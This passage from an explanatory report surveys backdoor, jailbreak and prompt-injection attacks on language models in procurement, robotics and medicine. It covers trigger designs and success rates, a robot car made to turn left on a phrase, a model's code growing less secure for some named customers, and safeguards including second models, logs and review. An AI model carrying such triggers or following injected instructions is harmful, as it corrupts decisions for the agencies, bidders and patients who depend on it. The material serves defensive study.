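Jiao and colleagues also used a scene as the trigger, such as one with a particular object by the roadside, so that the attacker would not need to alter the model's input. This was less reliable, with a success rate that averaged 78.2% but ranged from 36% to 100%. The backdoor also sometimes activated in scenes that only resembled the trigger. For PaLM 2 in the driving simulator, it activated in every intended scene and in 42% of similar ones. On the recorded scenes, false activations fell to 2%, but the success rate was only 36%, so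 an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to accept more failures.

In a third version, the trigger was in a database of past cases that the model consulted. The poisoned entries were accurate and were retrieved only when the current situation resembled them. A purchasing agency that lets its model look up old tenders would have the same weakness, and checking the archive for false statements would not reveal the trigger.

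In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested backdoors in a simulator and on a small robot car. They fine-tuned four open models on 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones (37.5% of the data). An attacker could poison that large a share only by supplying the finished add-on. The phrase "robot car" in a request was meant to make the vehicle turn left, whatever the user asked for.

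Planting the backdoor by training the model to write the wrong instruction in words usually failed. The car still moved correctly because the software then requested a machine-readable command, and the model based that command on the user's request. When the model was trained to write the wrong command itself, the attack succeeded about 83% of the time, and the models handled more than 93% of ordinary requests correctly. This suggests that corrupting the model's written reasoning may not be enough to change the agency's final ranking if separate software requests that ranking.

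| Study | Attack | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Jailbreak | Written driving plans from recorded video | 35 of 35 |
| Robey and colleagues | Jailbreak | Wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | 35 of 35 |
| Robey and colleagues | Jailbreak | Robot dog, counting only movements it physically made | 35 of 35 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Backdoor with a word | Driving simulator and recorded scenes | 100% |
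| Jiao and colleagues | Backdoor with a scene | Driving simulator and recorded scenes | 36–100% |
| Xie and Wei-Kocsis | Backdoor with a phrase | Simulator and physical robot car | About 83% on average |

Xie and Wei-Kocsis don't give separate results for the physical car or say how many trials they ran, so the robot dog is the clearest physical evidence here. That evidence comes from a jailbreak of a model that is long out of date.

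### Medicine

When models give medical advice, these attacks could affect patients who have no part in them. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Injected instructions succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of the most dangerous scenarios, which involved treatments such as thalidomide in pregnancy. The study did not test whether a doctor or pharmacist would have stopped the models' recommendations.

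Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested malicious prompts and poisoned fine-tuning on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks, using real patient data. Both open and commercial models were vulnerable. The poisoned data did not markedly lower the models' scores on medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores could miss the problem, as the agency's audit would.

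A targeted change can work without a trigger. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while maintaining its performance on other medical tasks. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts. Such a falsehood can appear whenever someone asks about the subject, so a test that includes the right question would find it more easily than it would find a backdoor.

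### Planted and accidental triggers

Jailbreaks of real products are well established, as AISI's work and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show. Real backdoors are harder to identify. Someone harmed by a hostile one might notice only an occasional bad decision. The Gaperon models contain a confirmed trigger, but their developers planted it for research and it only changes the output language.

Models can also acquire triggers that nobody planted. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a probable example in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and described the customer in 121 different ways, for example as a hospital or a firm based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each description and had another language model judge whether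 the resulting code was secure.

When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were, a relative increase of about 43%. References to Falun Gong and Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure, although they were irrelevant to the tasks.

The Tibet figure is uncertain. It comes from 250 programs (50 tasks with five attempts each), and the 8-point difference is only about twice its standard error. Among 120 comparisons, a few differences that large would probably occur by chance. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger because several politically sensitive topics had a similar effect.

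CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political content may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then affected the code it wrote. That would make the trigger an accident. The model's behaviour alone can't show whether it was, because a planted trigger could produce the same figures. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or from the people who prepared it.

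An accidental trigger can still cause harm. For example, it might make the purchasing agency's model rank bidders from one region lower. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the DeepSeek finding as an AI incident because of indirect harm. The classification is based on an experiment and on harm the code could cause if used, so it doesn't confirm that anyone was harmed.

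### Who acts, who is harmed and what helps

The three attacks need different people to act, and they leave different evidence.

| | Jailbreak or injection | Interrogation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A bidder or official, for each contract | Someone with access to the model's next-token choices | Someone who supplies data, an add-on or the model, and later someone who uses the trigger |
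| Who is harmed | The agency and rival bidders for that contract | Rival bidders if the marking scheme leaks, and anyone who trusts forced text | The agency and rival bidders on every contract where the trigger appears |
| How visible the error is | The instruction remains in the bid | Invisible in the finished text | The trigger may look like an ordinary word |
| Most useful safeguard | Standardising bids and checking them for instructions | Limiting access and logging forced tokens | Knowing the source of the model and data, and using a second model |

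Checking a model's source means checking everything that can change its behaviour. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists add-ons, vision models and software toolkits among the parts that attackers target. The model's instructions also need checking. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a robot whose altered instructions make it misbehave after a certain sequence of its own actions. The paper calls this a backdoor, although it involves no training and a scan of the model's weights would not detect it. The agency should therefore keep an approved copy of the model's instructions and regularly compare it with the version in use.

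A second model is useful against a backdoor if it comes from a different developer and doesn't share the poisoned data. Suppose the two models choose the same winner in 90% of the agency's contracts. Staff can then concentrate on the about 1,000 contracts where the models disagree, which should include most of the 20 with rigged rankings. The second model protects less against instructions inside a bid, because both models read the same bid and may both follow them.

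Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested a check of this kind by having another language model compare each command with the user's request. The attack's success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, but the car took 8 to 9 seconds to respond instead of less than one. That delay could be dangerous in a moving vehicle but does not matter in a tender that lasts weeks. The check was also easier than the agency's would be, because a left turn plainly contradicts an instruction to go forward, while it may be hard to tell which of two good bids is better.

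Logs help investigators work out what happened. For each ranking, the agency should keep the exact input, the model's version and settings, any text or token that a person supplied, and the output. An investigator can then search for instructions in a bid, rerun a suspicious ranking, or remove a suspected trigger and see whether the winner changes. Logs are much less useful if they were kept by the contractor who tampered with the model.

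*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, which covers health systems, recommends several layers of protection after a model is deployed. One reason to use several layers is that no single safeguard in the table covers all three attacks.

### Where human review fails

Official procedures often rely on a person to approve the model's decision. This works only if the reviewer would notice a mistake. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

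The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
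| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If officials reviewing bids behaved the same way, inexperienced ones would let through 16 of the 20 rigged rankings and very experienced ones 11. These numbers are only illustrative, because the AI system was simulated and rating a mammogram is very different from comparing bids. But a backdoored model would build trust in much the same way, because it works properly whenever the trigger is absent.

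Other research suggests the effect isn't limited to radiology. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong one. This is worrying for the agency because a model can write a convincing explanation for whichever bidder it ranks first. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed the same bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

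Results from ordinary practice are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors' notes showed no detectable difference whether or not a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments. However, the analysis did not test how often they caught serious mistakes.

Review can also fail when an official reads only the top three bids, because they can't notice that the model wrongly rejected the best one. Scoring the bids on some contracts before seeing the model's ranking avoids both this problem and automation bias, but choosing those contracts at random is an inefficient way to find a backdoor. A random sample of 500 would contain about one rigged ranking and 25 ordinary errors. Staff would do better to independently score the largest contracts and those where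 a second model disagrees. None of this helps if the reviewer is the person working with the bidder.

### Attack or ordinary error?

Some people would say that attention to attacks is misplaced, because models make so many mistakes on their own. UNIDIR calls hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements, an intrinsic limitation that neither larger models nor access to outside documents can entirely remove. It also described the use of language models for military planning as experimental in 2024. An officer who relied on such a system could have received bad advice even if no enemy had tampered with it.

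The experiments support this view, at least on frequency. In the DeepSeek tests, about 19 of every 27 vulnerable programs written for the Tibetan customer would be expected even without the mention of Tibet. GPT-3.5 chose wrongly on 28% of Jiao and colleagues' recorded road scenes even after clean fine-tuning. At 95% accuracy, the purchasing agency would have 500 ordinary errors a year and at most 20 rigged rankings.

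The 20 rigged rankings could still cost the agency more than the 500 ordinary errors. If an ordinary error costs £5,000 on average, all 500 cost £2.5 million. The rigged rankings would cost more than that if they averaged over £125,000 each, which is plausible if the attacker saves the trigger for large contracts. Ordinary errors affect contracts of every size and benefit different bidders, unless the model has an accidental bias, whereas an attacker chooses when to cause an error and makes sure the same bidder gains.

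Nobody knows how likely such an attack is, so the agency can't calculate which problem will cost it more. Ordinary error is certain to occur and deserves most of the routine testing. Several measures that reduce it, including independent scoring and a second model, also help against attacks. Checking the source of the training data and counting wins by bidder do less to reduce ordinary error, so the case for them depends on how much a dishonest supplier could gain.
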